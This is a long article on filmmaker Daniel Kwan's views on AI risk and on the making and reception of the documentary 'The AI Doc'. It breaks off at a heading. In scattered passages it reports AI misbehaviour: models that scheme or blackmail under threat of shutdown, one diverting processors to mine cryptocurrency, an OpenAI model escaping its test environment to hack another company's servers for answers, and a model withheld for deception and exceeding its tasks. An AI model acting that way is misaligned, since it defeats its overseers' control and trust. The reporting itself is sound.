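# Daniel Kwan on AI risk, The AI Doc and AI in filmmaking

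## Daniel Kwan's films and how he came to work on AI

Daniel Kwan is an American filmmaker who works with Daniel Scheinert as the directing duo Daniels. The two wrote and directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a 2022 science-fiction comedy that won seven Oscars, including best picture and best director. Kwan has since produced *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary about artificial intelligence that reached US cinemas in March 2026. He also helped launch the Creators Coalition on AI, a group that wants the entertainment industry to set shared standards for using the technology. He came to the subject through social media, which had made his career but which he had begun to distrust.

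Kwan and Scheinert met as students at Emerson College in Boston. In 2009, while both were working at a summer film camp, they took Kwan's new digital camera to a playground at two in the morning and shot *Swingers*, a 55-second short in which they collide on the swings and their facial features get mixed up. The video site Vimeo made it a staff pick. "The internet approved," Kwan recalled in Ebiri's *The Cult of Daniels* (2023), a profile in New York magazine, so they made another short, which also did well online. Scheinert then talked his way into shooting a music video for the band FM Belfast for free, and gradually involved Kwan, who ended up co-directing, editing and starring in it. They got an offer of $12,000 for the next one.

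Their biggest hit was the 2014 video for "Turn Down for What", by DJ Snake and Lil Jon, in which Kwan dances so violently that he crashes through the floors of an apartment building. By February 2023 it had 1.1 billion views on YouTube. The pair came up with the video while developing their first feature at the Sundance Institute's workshops, and Ebiri credits its success, together with the Sundance name, with getting the feature started. Kwan attributes much of this to recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what a site shows each user, and told Ebiri that their validation "has shaped our careers". Neither man says how much of the success was due to the algorithms and how much to people sharing the link.

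The feature *Swiss Army Man* (2016) stars Paul Dano as a castaway and Daniel Radcliffe as the flatulent corpse he befriends. It won the Directing Award at Sundance, according to Third Coast Review's *Filmmaking Duo Daniels on the Multiverse, Working with Film Royalty* (2022). *Everything Everywhere All at Once* followed six years later. It cost $25 million and earned about four times that, more than any earlier release from its studio, A24.

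### What the 2022 film has to do with the internet

The film's heroine, Evelyn Wang, runs a laundromat and is trying to get through a tax appointment when she learns that she can jump between parallel versions of her life. In one of those versions, her daughter has seen every universe at once and concluded that nothing matters. In the 2022 conversation *Daniel Kwan and Daniel Scheinert interviewed by Edgar Wright*, Scheinert told Wright, a British director, that the film never mentions the internet and yet "is totally a reaction to that". A news item on IMDb later credited the thought to both directors, but it was Scheinert's. He also compared the film's excess to scrolling through an endless feed in /Film's *The Daniels Know That Being On The Internet Is Like Everything Everywhere*.

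Kwan himself emphasized attention when he discussed the film. In the same /Film interview, from March 2022, he said the story was about people finding each other in a noisy world. He thought stories were failing to keep up with the internet, because a film takes years to make and the internet changes in milliseconds. He told NAB Amplify, a broadcasting-industry site, that the film is "about a mom learning to pay attention to her family in the chaos". He named information overload as the idea that drove the writing. He thought the "empathy fatigue" that people blamed on Covid had set in before the pandemic, because there was already too much to care about. A year later he told Ebiri that the two directors had made the film because they were overwhelmed, and that one of its problems was that they had tried too hard to compress everything.

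/Film opens its article with Kwan's remark that "that's what talking on Twitter is like", placed so that it seems to describe how dense the film is. But in the interview below, he was responding to Scheinert's point that two characters in one scene can each believe they are in a different genre of movie. Kwan was talking about people who cannot hear each other, which is closer to what worries him now.

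The more sweeping readings of the film come from other people. Wright called it a metaphor for modern technology, whose endless connections he finds as debilitating as they are helpful, and Ebiri likened its pace to answering the boss's email while arguing with strangers on Twitter. Both directors were harsher about the companies involved in a note they wrote for A24, quoted in No Film School's *How Daniels Transformed Their Overwhelming Feelings into 'Everything Everywhere All at Once'*. They recalled that when they sat down to write at the end of 2016, billion-dollar corporations were treating every minute of people's lives as real estate to buy up and sell. It is unknown which of them drafted that sentence. AI does not come up in the /Film interview or in Ebiri's profile.

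### The Runway reports

After the Oscars, several outlets presented the film as an early triumph for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video after training on large amounts of existing material. Axios' *Runway brings AI movie-making to the masses* (2023) called the editing tools of Runway, a New York company that builds such systems, "critical" to making the film.

The claim has a small basis in fact. Evan Halleck, one of the visual-effects artists, used a Runway tool on the scene in which mother and daughter are two rocks in a desert. The tool does rotoscoping, which means cutting an object out of moving footage so that an artist can change what lies behind it. People otherwise do this by tracing the outline frame by frame. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, told Amazon, which sells cloud services to Runway, that Halleck got a clean cut of the rocks while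 sand and dust moved around them, and that the tool reduced days of work to minutes.

The film's effects team confirms the use but disputes nearly all the claims based on it. The effects supervisor Zak Stoltz said at a Los Angeles festival panel in August 2023, as MovieMaker reported, that someone had used a rotoscoping tool for about one shot. He thought ordinary methods would have worked as well or better, and probably as fast, because the software was so weak then. For scale, Hogg (2023), in *The Art of Being Everything Everywhere All at Once*, counts nearly 500 effects shots by six artists. Halleck's comments to Variety, relayed by Axios, also suggest limited use, since he wished he had had Runway's tools earlier instead of spending weeks on manual work.

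In that scene, the tool separated rocks from their background. According to published accounts, it generated none of the image, so the scene is poor evidence of what generative AI can do in a film. Ethan Feldbau, the lead effects artist, told the same panel that theirs was probably one of the last films made before generative AI arrived. The sequence that looks most like machine output, in which Evelyn's face flickers through dozens of universes, was made slowly by hand. According to Hogg, Kwan shot most of the backgrounds himself on a pocket camera, some of them on holiday, and preparation began months before production.

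Kwan spotted one of the offending headlines and pointed it out to Scheinert, who publicly objected, telling the audience that the film was "frame by frame the opposite of an AI-generated movie". A week later, a Fortune (2023) essay on AI in Hollywood named the film as the kind of small production whose makers stood to gain from the savings.

### From *The Social Dilemma* to SXSW

Kwan told Den of Geek, for its March 2026 article *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, that his path to working on AI began with frustration that anything he wanted to show people had to pass through algorithms first. He came to feel that he was competing with the technology for his audience. Then he saw *The Social Dilemma*, Jeff Orlowski's 2020 Netflix documentary about the harm social media does, particularly to the young. One of its leading voices was Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded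 the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a non-profit that campaigns on social media and now on AI. Harris argued that platforms earn money from engagement, and outraged posts engage people more than thoughtful ones, so the business rewards outrage whatever its founders intended. Kwan now describes social media as a first, infant form of AI.

CHT also makes a podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, which Harris hosts with his co-founder Aza Raskin. Kwan appeared on it in March 2026 with Jonathan Wang, who produced *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and Ted Tremper, a producer with a background in comedy and journalism. In the episode, *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, each of the three begins the story at a different point.

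Wang says he listened to hundreds of hours of the show during the pandemic. He contacted Raskin during the film's run in 2022, and the filmmakers met Raskin and Harris around the time of a screening at the Castro Theatre in San Francisco. Wang had expected the usual Hollywood meeting, in which admirers ask to be introduced, but the two men were already deeply troubled by AI. He says their work together grew out of that conversation. His own concern about AI began with the environment, as he was already losing sleep over the climate when he learned how much energy AI would need.

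Kwan's account begins after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in November 2022. He says Harris and Raskin approached the filmmakers to ask how much they knew about AI and about large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. "We knew a little bit, but not enough," he said. They agreed that the technology was coming, that the world was not ready for it and that people would need clarity. Kwan and Wang decided to use what influence the film had given them to make something, though they did not yet know whether it would be a documentary or a drama. Kwan gave Den of Geek a simpler version, in which he saw that AI would affect every industry and realised that he had to make a documentary. The podcast version, which includes the period of indecision, is probably more accurate.

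Harris and Raskin had their own reason to cultivate filmmakers. They wanted an AI equivalent of *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war that more than a hundred million Americans watched in one night. Raskin dates that wish to "The AI Dilemma", a talk the two gave to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* says that people inside the AI industry had come to the group with concerns, and that its staff recognised the pattern from social media, where abilities had grown faster than anyone's capacity to steer them, under competitive pressure. The video's description, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*, says that existing AI already posed catastrophic risks to a functioning society, that companies were racing to release it without adequate safety measures,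 and that institutions would need upgrading to cope. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* won its Oscars on 12 March, and GPT-4, the model that made much of the public take notice of AI, came out two days later.

Harris himself had been slow to reach this position. He told Den of Geek that when he was at Google in 2013, he did not take seriously the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The idea seemed mystical to him, while social media was already a runaway system. The largest of those AGI dangers is existential risk, the risk that something causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's future. The documentary Kwan later produced discusses it.

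Tremper was the last to get involved. He remembers walking down Tenth Avenue in New York when Kwan, a friend of many years, called to say he should listen to "The AI Dilemma". Kwan explained that social media companies had competed for people's lowest impulses, and that AI companies would compete for intimacy with them. Tremper said on the Center for Humane Technology podcast that Kwan never tells him to do anything and only suggests, rather coyly, that something might be worth looking into, whereas Wang said on the same recording that Kwan simply tells him.

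The three accounts are broadly consistent, since each man starts from when he became involved: Wang in 2022, Kwan in the months after ChatGPT's release, and Tremper no earlier than March 2023. But they gave these accounts several years later, in the week of the film's release, to two hosts who appear in it. The one piece of independent evidence from the time is from Ebiri, who in February 2023 found the Daniels reading philosophers, futurists and activists on the "metacrisis", the idea that climate change, political extremism and economic turmoil share a deeper cause. On the podcast, Kwan names one such thinker, Daniel Schmachtenberger, whom Harris says the filmmakers first heard there. Kwan says he has kept in mind for four or five years Schmachtenberger's view that people who cannot solve the crisis of communication and coordination will not solve any of the others. That means he first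 heard it before ChatGPT's release or very close to it. He was already reading about this problem when he came to see AI as a new and urgent case of it.

Kwan's first sizeable public discussion of AI came in March 2024, when the Daniels gave a keynote at South by Southwest (SXSW), the festival in Austin where their film had premiered two years before. The keynote was titled "How We Pulled Off *Everything Everywhere All at Once*", but according to the blurb in Emerson Today's *Emersonians Will Be Everywhere All at Once at SXSW 2024* (2024), they had run out of new things to say about that. They talked about AI, the climate and the collapse of any agreed truth. No Film School's *Daniels Talks AI* (2024) reported that festival audiences had booed that week when industry speakers praised AI in clips shown before screenings.

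Sumability's *Daniels duo voices AI anxiety and algorithm alarms at SXSW*, an automated digest of a press report, is the best available record of who said what, though it is thin. According to the digest, Kwan said that AI terrified him and that he worried about how fast companies were putting it into every part of life. He described workers chasing AI in the hope of staying ahead of it, knowing that it could replace them, with nothing lasting left between employer and employee. The Daniels told the audience that they had themselves earned their early living by chasing the algorithm on YouTube. Scheinert advised people to think hard about why they were using AI, and whether it was improving their lives or only making money for billionaires.

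## Kwan's argument about where AI is heading

Kwan laid out parts of a single argument about AI in interviews and panels between January and March 2026, most of them to promote *The AI Doc*. The argument starts with social media and ends with what he calls the default path, the future that follows if nobody coordinates and the largest technology companies set the terms on which everyone else uses AI.

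### From social media to the default path

Kwan sees social media as an early form of AI that bad incentives made harmful. He grants that many of the people building today's AI have high ideals, but he told Den of Geek that they are releasing a neutral technology into a system of incentives that makes it "extractive", meaning companies use it to gather power and resources for themselves. He thinks big tech has already broken its social contract with the public and that nobody should trust it as it stands.

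The comparison with social media is loose, because social media companies depend on engagement, while AI companies also charge for subscriptions. At SXSW in March 2026, Tremper told the audience that their $20 monthly subscriptions gave them leverage over AI companies, according to No Film School's *Daniel Kwan Spent 3 Years Staring into the AI Abyss*. The two industries are more clearly alike in the competitive pressure they face.

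Kwan thinks that pressure is now worse because countries have joined in. In HITRECORD's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*, a January 2026 conversation with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, he described an arms race among corporations and nations that rewards whoever deploys fastest. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, an interview on the distributor's website, he added political and ideological drivers to the economic ones. By ideological he means what the builders believe about AI and the stories they tell themselves about its future. He recalled realising after talking to Harris and Raskin that "there were no adults in the room" and that people were building and deploying the technology with no plan.

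Kwan expects AI, by default, to follow the same pattern as ride-hailing and streaming, his usual examples. A company releases something cheap and exciting that disrupts an industry and the protections people in it had. The company wins so much of the market that nobody can compete, and then it dictates the terms. None of this requires AI to be as good as its makers promise. Kwan told Gordon-Levitt that even if AI is a financial bubble and it bursts, the capabilities will remain, just as the internet outlived the dot-com crash.

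Kwan says political polarisation leads to gridlock and then inaction, and that while everyone else is fighting, people with money and influence do as they please. He sees an opening in AI because Americans on the right and the left both want something done about it. Some evidence supports him. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for keeping AI under human control, include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The campaigners published the declaration with a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until someone proves it safe.

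Campaigners' polls deserve some caution, but if the figure is even roughly right, it is a problem for Kwan's argument. Voters who already agree this much can't be gridlocked over the basic question, so something else must be holding up the laws they want. The companies' influence and the rivalry between nations, which he also cites, would have to account for more of the delay. Kwan could reply that he is warning about the future, since he says the AI debate must not become polarised the way everything else has.

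This is why he follows Schmachtenberger in putting coordination first. He imagines teachers, truck drivers, doctors and filmmakers pushing back together, which the technology industry would find hard to ignore. Eventually they might influence governments too, and people in Singapore, Australia or Indonesia could press those at the top for a global agreement. He expects disagreement, and at SXSW he distinguished destructive conflict from the "generative" kind, which is good-faith argument that produces new ideas.

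His favourite example is Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. Tang built online platforms whose algorithms looked for points on which people with different views agreed. Kwan told Focus Features that enough of these small agreements created the trust that citizens and lawmakers needed to take on more divisive issues. The example supports his claim that algorithms do different things under different incentives. It is weaker support for coordination among rivals, because Tang's participants were not competing for a market. An AI company might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still gain by not slowing down itself. Somebody would have to check that companies kept an agreement and penalise those that didn't, and Kwan has said little about how that would work between countries.

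### What he does not claim

Kwan hopes that people will leave the film certain of only one thing, that "the default path we're on is not the one we want". He said on the Center for Humane Technology podcast that making it had humbled him. He had met the people building AI and the people most afraid of it, and found that everyone knew something and everyone had blind spots. He came away without the answers. A person can consistently reject the current path without knowing which one to take instead, but this uncertainty fits a little awkwardly with Kwan's urgency. Puchko (2026), in *'The AI Doc' producer Daniel Kwan on the future*, reports his view that the time to be on the fence about AI is over, and someone he persuades might reasonably ask what to do next.

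Kwan also often talks about grief. He jokes that everyone who joined the film got a welcome and an apology, because they would have to mourn the future they had expected to live in. One journalist who had seen the film kept telling him "it's over, man", and Kwan tried to assure him that this was a stage in the journey. He says people should grieve whether they think AI is the best technology or the worst, but he denies that the worst outcomes are inevitable. At SXSW he said that losing the expected future is inevitable, and in the same session he urged people to break free of technological determinism, the belief that technology fixes the course of society. The two remarks are compatible if he means that people can still shape how AI is used, even though its arrival is settled.

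In these interviews and panels, Kwan gives no probability of human extinction and no date for AGI. The closest he has come is signing the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched in October 2025. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* lists him among the signatories. The statement's preamble mentions potential human extinction alongside other concerns, including economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties.

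Kwan's case rests on power, trust and incentives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about where AI is heading by default, argued in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AGI could arrive by 2029 and that the race between the US and China could end in a takeover by AI systems whose goals differ from those of humans. When Kwan and Harris spoke to Den of Geek together, Harris gave the technical warnings. He described models that scheme or blackmail when told they face shutdown, and one at the Chinese company Alibaba that began diverting processors to mine cryptocurrency during training, without being prompted.

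Better incentives may not be enough to make AI safe, because a model that acts against its developers' wishes could be dangerous even in a patient, public-spirited laboratory. The argument that AI is a neutral technology spoiled by bad incentives doesn't address this risk. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, describes a case from that summer in which a model under test at OpenAI escaped its test environment and hacked into another AI company's servers to get the answers. Competition may have made such accidents more likely, but it doesn't explain why the model did it. Jonathan Wang's view is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is neutral. He said on the podcast that AI's good and bad sides are so bound together that nobody can filter out the bad.

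### Slowing down or steering

In the January conversation, Kwan said the real dividing line was between people who want to move fast and break things and people who want to slow down and get this right. Gordon-Levitt immediately objected. He dislikes talk of slowing down because he thinks it accepts a false choice promoted by venture capitalists who call themselves accelerationists. He would rather go fast and steer, building good alternatives quickly. Kwan agreed that stopping completely was not viable and could do damage, and said disagreements like this were the reason to have a coalition.

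By March he had changed where he drew the line. He said at SXSW that the only line that matters is between people who want to work together and people who don't. That distinction doesn't consider speed, and it leaves room for Gordon-Levitt. It might also leave room for some accelerationists, who may be willing to work with others.

The two men agree more than the exchange suggests. Both signed the superintelligence statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and strong public support. So although Gordon-Levitt wants AI development to move fast, he and Kwan both support halting it at that point. In a video about the statement, Gordon-Levitt objected to "one big product that does everything" and asked why companies couldn't build separate tools for curing diseases or for national security. Kwan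 likewise told Focus Features that AI makes most sense for specific, narrow uses.

Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, as saying that the proposal is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that any reasonable version would leave AI development largely unaffected for the next few years. The institute's previous attempt, a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since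 proposed a much more specific plan, which aims to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

Gordon-Levitt also called the geopolitical race "a bit of sleight of hand", more of an excuse for businesses to make money and consolidate power. "Exactly," Kwan replied, but he went on to talk about global coordination against the arms race as though it were real. If the race is mainly an excuse, American law could accomplish a lot by itself, but if it is real, a country that holds back may let another take the lead. In September 2026, American technology leaders called for a slowdown, and Beijing dismissed the calls as fear-mongering in a three-sentence statement, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*. That is some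 evidence that the race is real, though so short a statement is little evidence of what China would accept in a negotiation. Harris thinks limits are possible because neither Xi Jinping nor Donald Trump wants an AI that he can't control.

People who expect great things from AI raise a different objection, that delay also harms people. If slowing AI progress delays a cancer drug by two years, patients the drug could have saved will die in the meantime. Harris, who is not an accelerationist, conceded on the podcast that the possible gains in science, medicine and energy are beyond most people's comprehension. *Hollywood Needs AI*, a guest column in TheWrap, makes a smaller version of the point about film, arguing that studios and artists who focus only on regulation are losing vital time.

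Harris answers that cancer drugs do not prevent an attack with a biological weapon, but such an attack could leave a world unable to enjoy the drugs. That is a good reply if the danger is a catastrophe. It gives less support to Kwan, whose main worry is concentrated power, unless that power would also be impossible to take back. The compromise of fast, narrow tools would also give up part of what the optimists hope for if the largest scientific gains turn out to come from general-purpose systems.

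### Two claims against the events of 2026

Kwan told Gordon-Levitt in January that "we can't rely on federal government" because of the arms race. In July the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the federal government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Tang reports that founders and chief scientists signed it in a personal capacity. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to keeping outside evaluators permanently on site, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly followed.

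In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei then proposed laws that would require risk assessments, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage.

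For 2026, Kwan was largely right. The push for restraint came from inside the companies, and a presidential adviser attacked it. Kwan had allowed for such allies when he told Gordon-Levitt that the technology industry is not a monolith and that many people in it are horrified by what is happening. But he should take Sacks's objection seriously. On the default path, the largest companies set the terms, and they could do that by drafting the safety rules, particularly if only they could afford to comply.

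The claim may not hold for long. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The election was also a modest success for the sort of public pressure Kwan wants. Transformer found that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races.

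Kwan's view of these events is unclear. His readily available statements on AI policy date from before May, and Tremper presented the Creators Coalition on AI's public update in June, as Sundance Collab's *Exploring AI with the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI)* (2026) shows.

Kwan's other claim, that the arms race pushes companies to deploy as fast as possible, has a clear counterexample. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

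OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell, despite intense competition, so competitive incentives do not always determine what a company does. Still, the decision may not have gone far against those incentives. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Kwan's argument is stronger if he means that competition makes every delay expensive and therefore short. But the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market were in the model's own behaviour, a part of the problem that Kwan mostly leaves to Harris.

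## The AI Doc: how it was made, what it says and how it was received

*The AI Doc* is a 104-minute documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. In the film, Roher is about to become a father and asks people who build, study or fear AI what sort of world his child will live in. The word "apocaloptimist", coined for the subtitle, means someone who takes both the dangers and the promise of AI seriously. Roher had already won an Oscar for *Navalny*, a 2022 film about the Russian opposition leader. Tyrell makes short documentaries with stop-motion animation.

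Kwan produced the film with Wang, Tremper, Shane Boris and Diane Becker. He told Focus Features that he was "mostly a creative producer" who had to make sure everyone felt heard, and he gave Tremper much of the credit for getting people on camera.

### Two and a half years instead of nine months

Kwan and Wang had met the *Navalny* team during the 2023 awards season and asked Roher to direct. He refused at first, with an expletive, because he had just finished *Navalny*. They told him the subject was too important to turn down. Even after starting work, Roher thought he had made a grave mistake, according to Silverstein's account of the premiere for the Sundance Institute, *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (2026).

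The producers meant to make the film quickly, but it took two and a half years. Harris recalled a plan of about nine months when he interviewed them for the Center for Humane Technology podcast. In Boris FX's *The AI Doc*, the editor Daysha Broadway remembers a plan of about a year. Wang said they had wanted to be first to market, but every simpler version left out something important or would have alienated people who would then attack the film.

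Tremper did background interviews with more than a hundred people and found confidential sources among current or former employees of every leading AI laboratory. Silverstein puts the team's preliminary interviews at roughly 140. The filmmakers then interviewed over 40 people on camera, which produced more than 3,300 pages of transcripts. They asked everyone what AI is and, at the end, how a documentary about it could go wrong. Some feared the film would be a killer-robot movie. Others thought the filmmakers might miss that AI was all hype to drive up share prices. Roher told TheWrap that at times 12 people were working as directors, producers and editors at once.

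The team approached the heads of five AI companies, and three took part: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Silverstein says Elon Musk of xAI also declined, but Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, says he agreed and never showed up.

Kwan told Den of Geek that such people have no incentive to speak on camera without some control over the message. He said the film was meant to be even-handed enough to include both the people most frightened of AI and those most excited about it, though a few participants were annoyed about sharing it with their opponents. So balance was a way to get access as well as a principle.

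### From dread to hope and back

Roher begins by asking how the technology works, and the people he interviews soon turn to how it might go wrong, including human extinction. He goes home and shares his fears with his pregnant wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, who tells him to find hope. The optimists he meets next talk about personal tutors for every student and medical diagnosis at home. One tells him there has never been a better time to have a child.

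He then tries to work out how to keep the benefits without the harms, but finds he can't separate them. So he goes to the company chiefs, who ought to know how. Altman, who is also expecting a child, says he isn't scared. According to Tremper, Roher comes away with no real reassurance, and the last part of the film covers what ordinary people can do and rejects the idea that the present course is inevitable.

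Wang says this order follows what the filmmakers went through, but it was also partly created in the edit. The linguist Emily Bender, who appears in the film, has become one of its harshest critics. In Muldowney and Bender (2026), *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, she and the journalist Decca Muldowney point out that Roher presents the people in the third part as a new group, although many of the clips come from interviews that viewers have already seen. Documentary editors do this routinely, but it means that Roher's changes of mind on screen are not a reliable record of which arguments persuaded him, or when.

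Kwan told Focus Features that the team's first "aha" moment was realising that both directors were about to become fathers for the first time. Roher told TheWrap that he suggested framing the film around this on impulse, during a Zoom call. The babies were born a week apart. Kwan liked the parallel between having a child and humanity bringing something unknown into the world.

Harris and Raskin hoped that *The AI Doc* would do for AI what *The Day After* had done for nuclear war in 1983. After seeing that film, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed, and four years later he signed an arms-reduction treaty with the Soviet Union. Harris grants that the film did not solve the problem by itself. Kwan finds the comparison difficult because nuclear war has one basic worst case, which a film can show and an audience can agree to reject. AI affects so many parts of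 life that "you could make a million movies", so the producers settled on one family's story.

They also wanted to avoid the usual look of a technology documentary. Roher paints constantly and has filled notebooks since he became an adult. One scene cycles rapidly through his drawings to convey a panic attack. In POV's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, Tyrell said they made the animation by hand, without AI, partly to oppose the digital world. He wanted viewers to see small mistakes, such as fingerprints on a puppet.

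### Did it let people off too easily?

Kwan defends the film's even-handedness by arguing that a polarised debate would leave the powerful free to do as they like. Wang quotes Tremper as saying that the film is a first date and isn't trying to get anyone to marry. By October 2026, 86% of the 57 reviews counted by Rotten Tomatoes were favourable, though Metacritic's weighted average of ten reviews was only 65 out of 100. Next Best Picture (2026) called it the definitive documentary about AI so far and gave it eight out of ten, but wondered whether it was already out of date.

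TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) criticizes the film for giving company chiefs with a huge financial interest in AI the same weight as the people warning about it, without dealing with the conflict of interest. The chiefs tell Roher to go ahead and have a child, and they promise a world where nobody needs to work. The film addresses how people without jobs would pay for anything only late and briefly. The review finds the film's closing message, that both sides have problems and we all have to do our best, generic.

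The weakest of these complaints is that the film came too late. The review faults it for missing the sexual images of real people that Musk's chatbot Grok had begun producing. But even if the film had covered those images in January, it would still have missed the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment that summer. Tremper said the team looked for things that would be as true in six years as in six months. They chose to emphasize the competition between companies, which was still driving events in December.

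The conflict of interest is harder to answer. Tremper argues that AI chiefs, unlike the industrialists who hid the dangers of asbestos or leaded petrol, say openly that their product could cause a catastrophe, but that they also hype it for their own reasons. Roher needed to press them on this, because warning that AI is enormously dangerous also promotes it as powerful. After a May screening at Dartmouth College, a panel of academics agreed that the film had included diverse voices but amplified hype and anxiety that help AI companies win investment and contracts, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices*.

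Wang calls Roher the film's "BS meter" because he stops people and asks exactly what they mean. This is a good way to get clear statements, but they can still be false. Muldowney and Bender cite a speaker who says, unchallenged, that AI can make images "from scratch", when image generators depend on vast collections of pictures, many taken without permission.

Some critics wanted more about the harms AI is already causing. Tallerico admired Roher's curiosity but wanted harder questions about class and wealth, since life-changing technology rarely reaches everyone. He also thought the film gave too little time to programs that "nudify" photographs and to chatbots that can teach people how to kill themselves. Silverstein, writing for the institute whose festival had just premiered the film, was kinder. He says it doesn't brush these harms aside, and lists suicides, deepfake abuse (AI-made images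 that falsely show real people) and the environmental impact of data centres among its subjects. He and Tallerico mostly disagree about whether the film gives these harms enough time.

TheWrap's reviewer was also surprised that a film shown to a festival full of filmmakers barely covered the threat to their work. Its makers were worried about this threat. Roher told POV that he expects fewer writers, cinematographers and directors, and the Creators Coalition on AI grew out of the production. Kwan apparently addressed that concern mostly through the coalition rather than the film.

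Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, a rival documentary at the same Sundance, focuses on AI's history. She traces the field's ideas to eugenics and the founding of statistics, and covers the labour and environmental damage behind today's systems. In O'Sullivan (2026), *'What's happening is horrifying'*, Veatch objects to comparisons between the two films, saying there is a large difference between being "in the pocket of Big Tech" and being independent. She gives no evidence that technology companies paid for *The AI Doc* or controlled it. She notes that Sundance now takes money from big technology companies, but the festival showed her film too.

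Her criticism about whose voices count is stronger. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru appears in both films and has rejected Roher's, saying on LinkedIn that its makers had used people like her "like chocolate chips". Veatch agrees that they "sprinkled in diversity". Wang says Becker fought during production for women and diverse voices to be heard on AI, so at least one producer was aware of the problem. Gebru's complaint is about how the filmmakers then used those voices.

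The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacked the film from the opposite direction. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, she argues that the film flatters people who predict doom and hides how extreme some of them are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns in the film of humanity's abrupt extermination, once wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. She thinks viewers should have known this, because it would have helped them judge him.

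Her factual corrections are mixed:

- An interviewee tells Roher that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that researchers went through hundreds of prompts to get that result. Nobody had trained the model to blackmail, but viewers needed to know that the researchers had built a situation that pushed it that way.
- Another says that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt lists consumer, civil-rights and privacy laws that already apply. Those laws mostly govern what companies do with AI products, so they don't say much about development, which was his subject.
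- The journalist Karen Hao warns that data centres could leave people short of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt answers that in Maricopa County, Arizona, data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses 29 billion. That is a useful sense of scale, but it comes from one county.

TheWrap's reviewer, Bender and Weiss-Blatt make much the same criticism, that Roher let people make large claims and seldom checked them. They disagree about which people benefited, but criticism from both directions does not show that the film got the balance about right.

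### Harris and Raskin's part in it

Harris and Raskin prompted the project, appear in the film and campaigned around its release. *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday*, a newsletter their organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, sent the week of the release, urged readers to buy tickets, offered a discussion guide and invited them to join "The Human Movement", the organisation's campaign to change AI's course. Weiss-Blatt says the film presents Harris as standing between the pessimists and the optimists, gradually adopts his account, and ends with his call to action and a QR code to a website.

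She also reports that the Center received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. She doesn't allege that any of the money paid for the film or bought control of the edit, but the grant does make Harris a poor choice for a neutral judge.

The producers are open about the connection, and they interviewed plenty of people who disagree with Harris. Tremper enjoyed putting opposing views to Harris because they upset him and drew out a precise rebuttal. This tested Harris, but it also gave the editors his best material. The one conclusion Kwan wants every viewer to reach is that the default path is the wrong one, which is also the Center's campaign message in nearly the same words. The film surveys a broad range of views but ends up agreeing with one of its participants, so viewers have reason to treat the ending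 as advocacy.

### Who saw it

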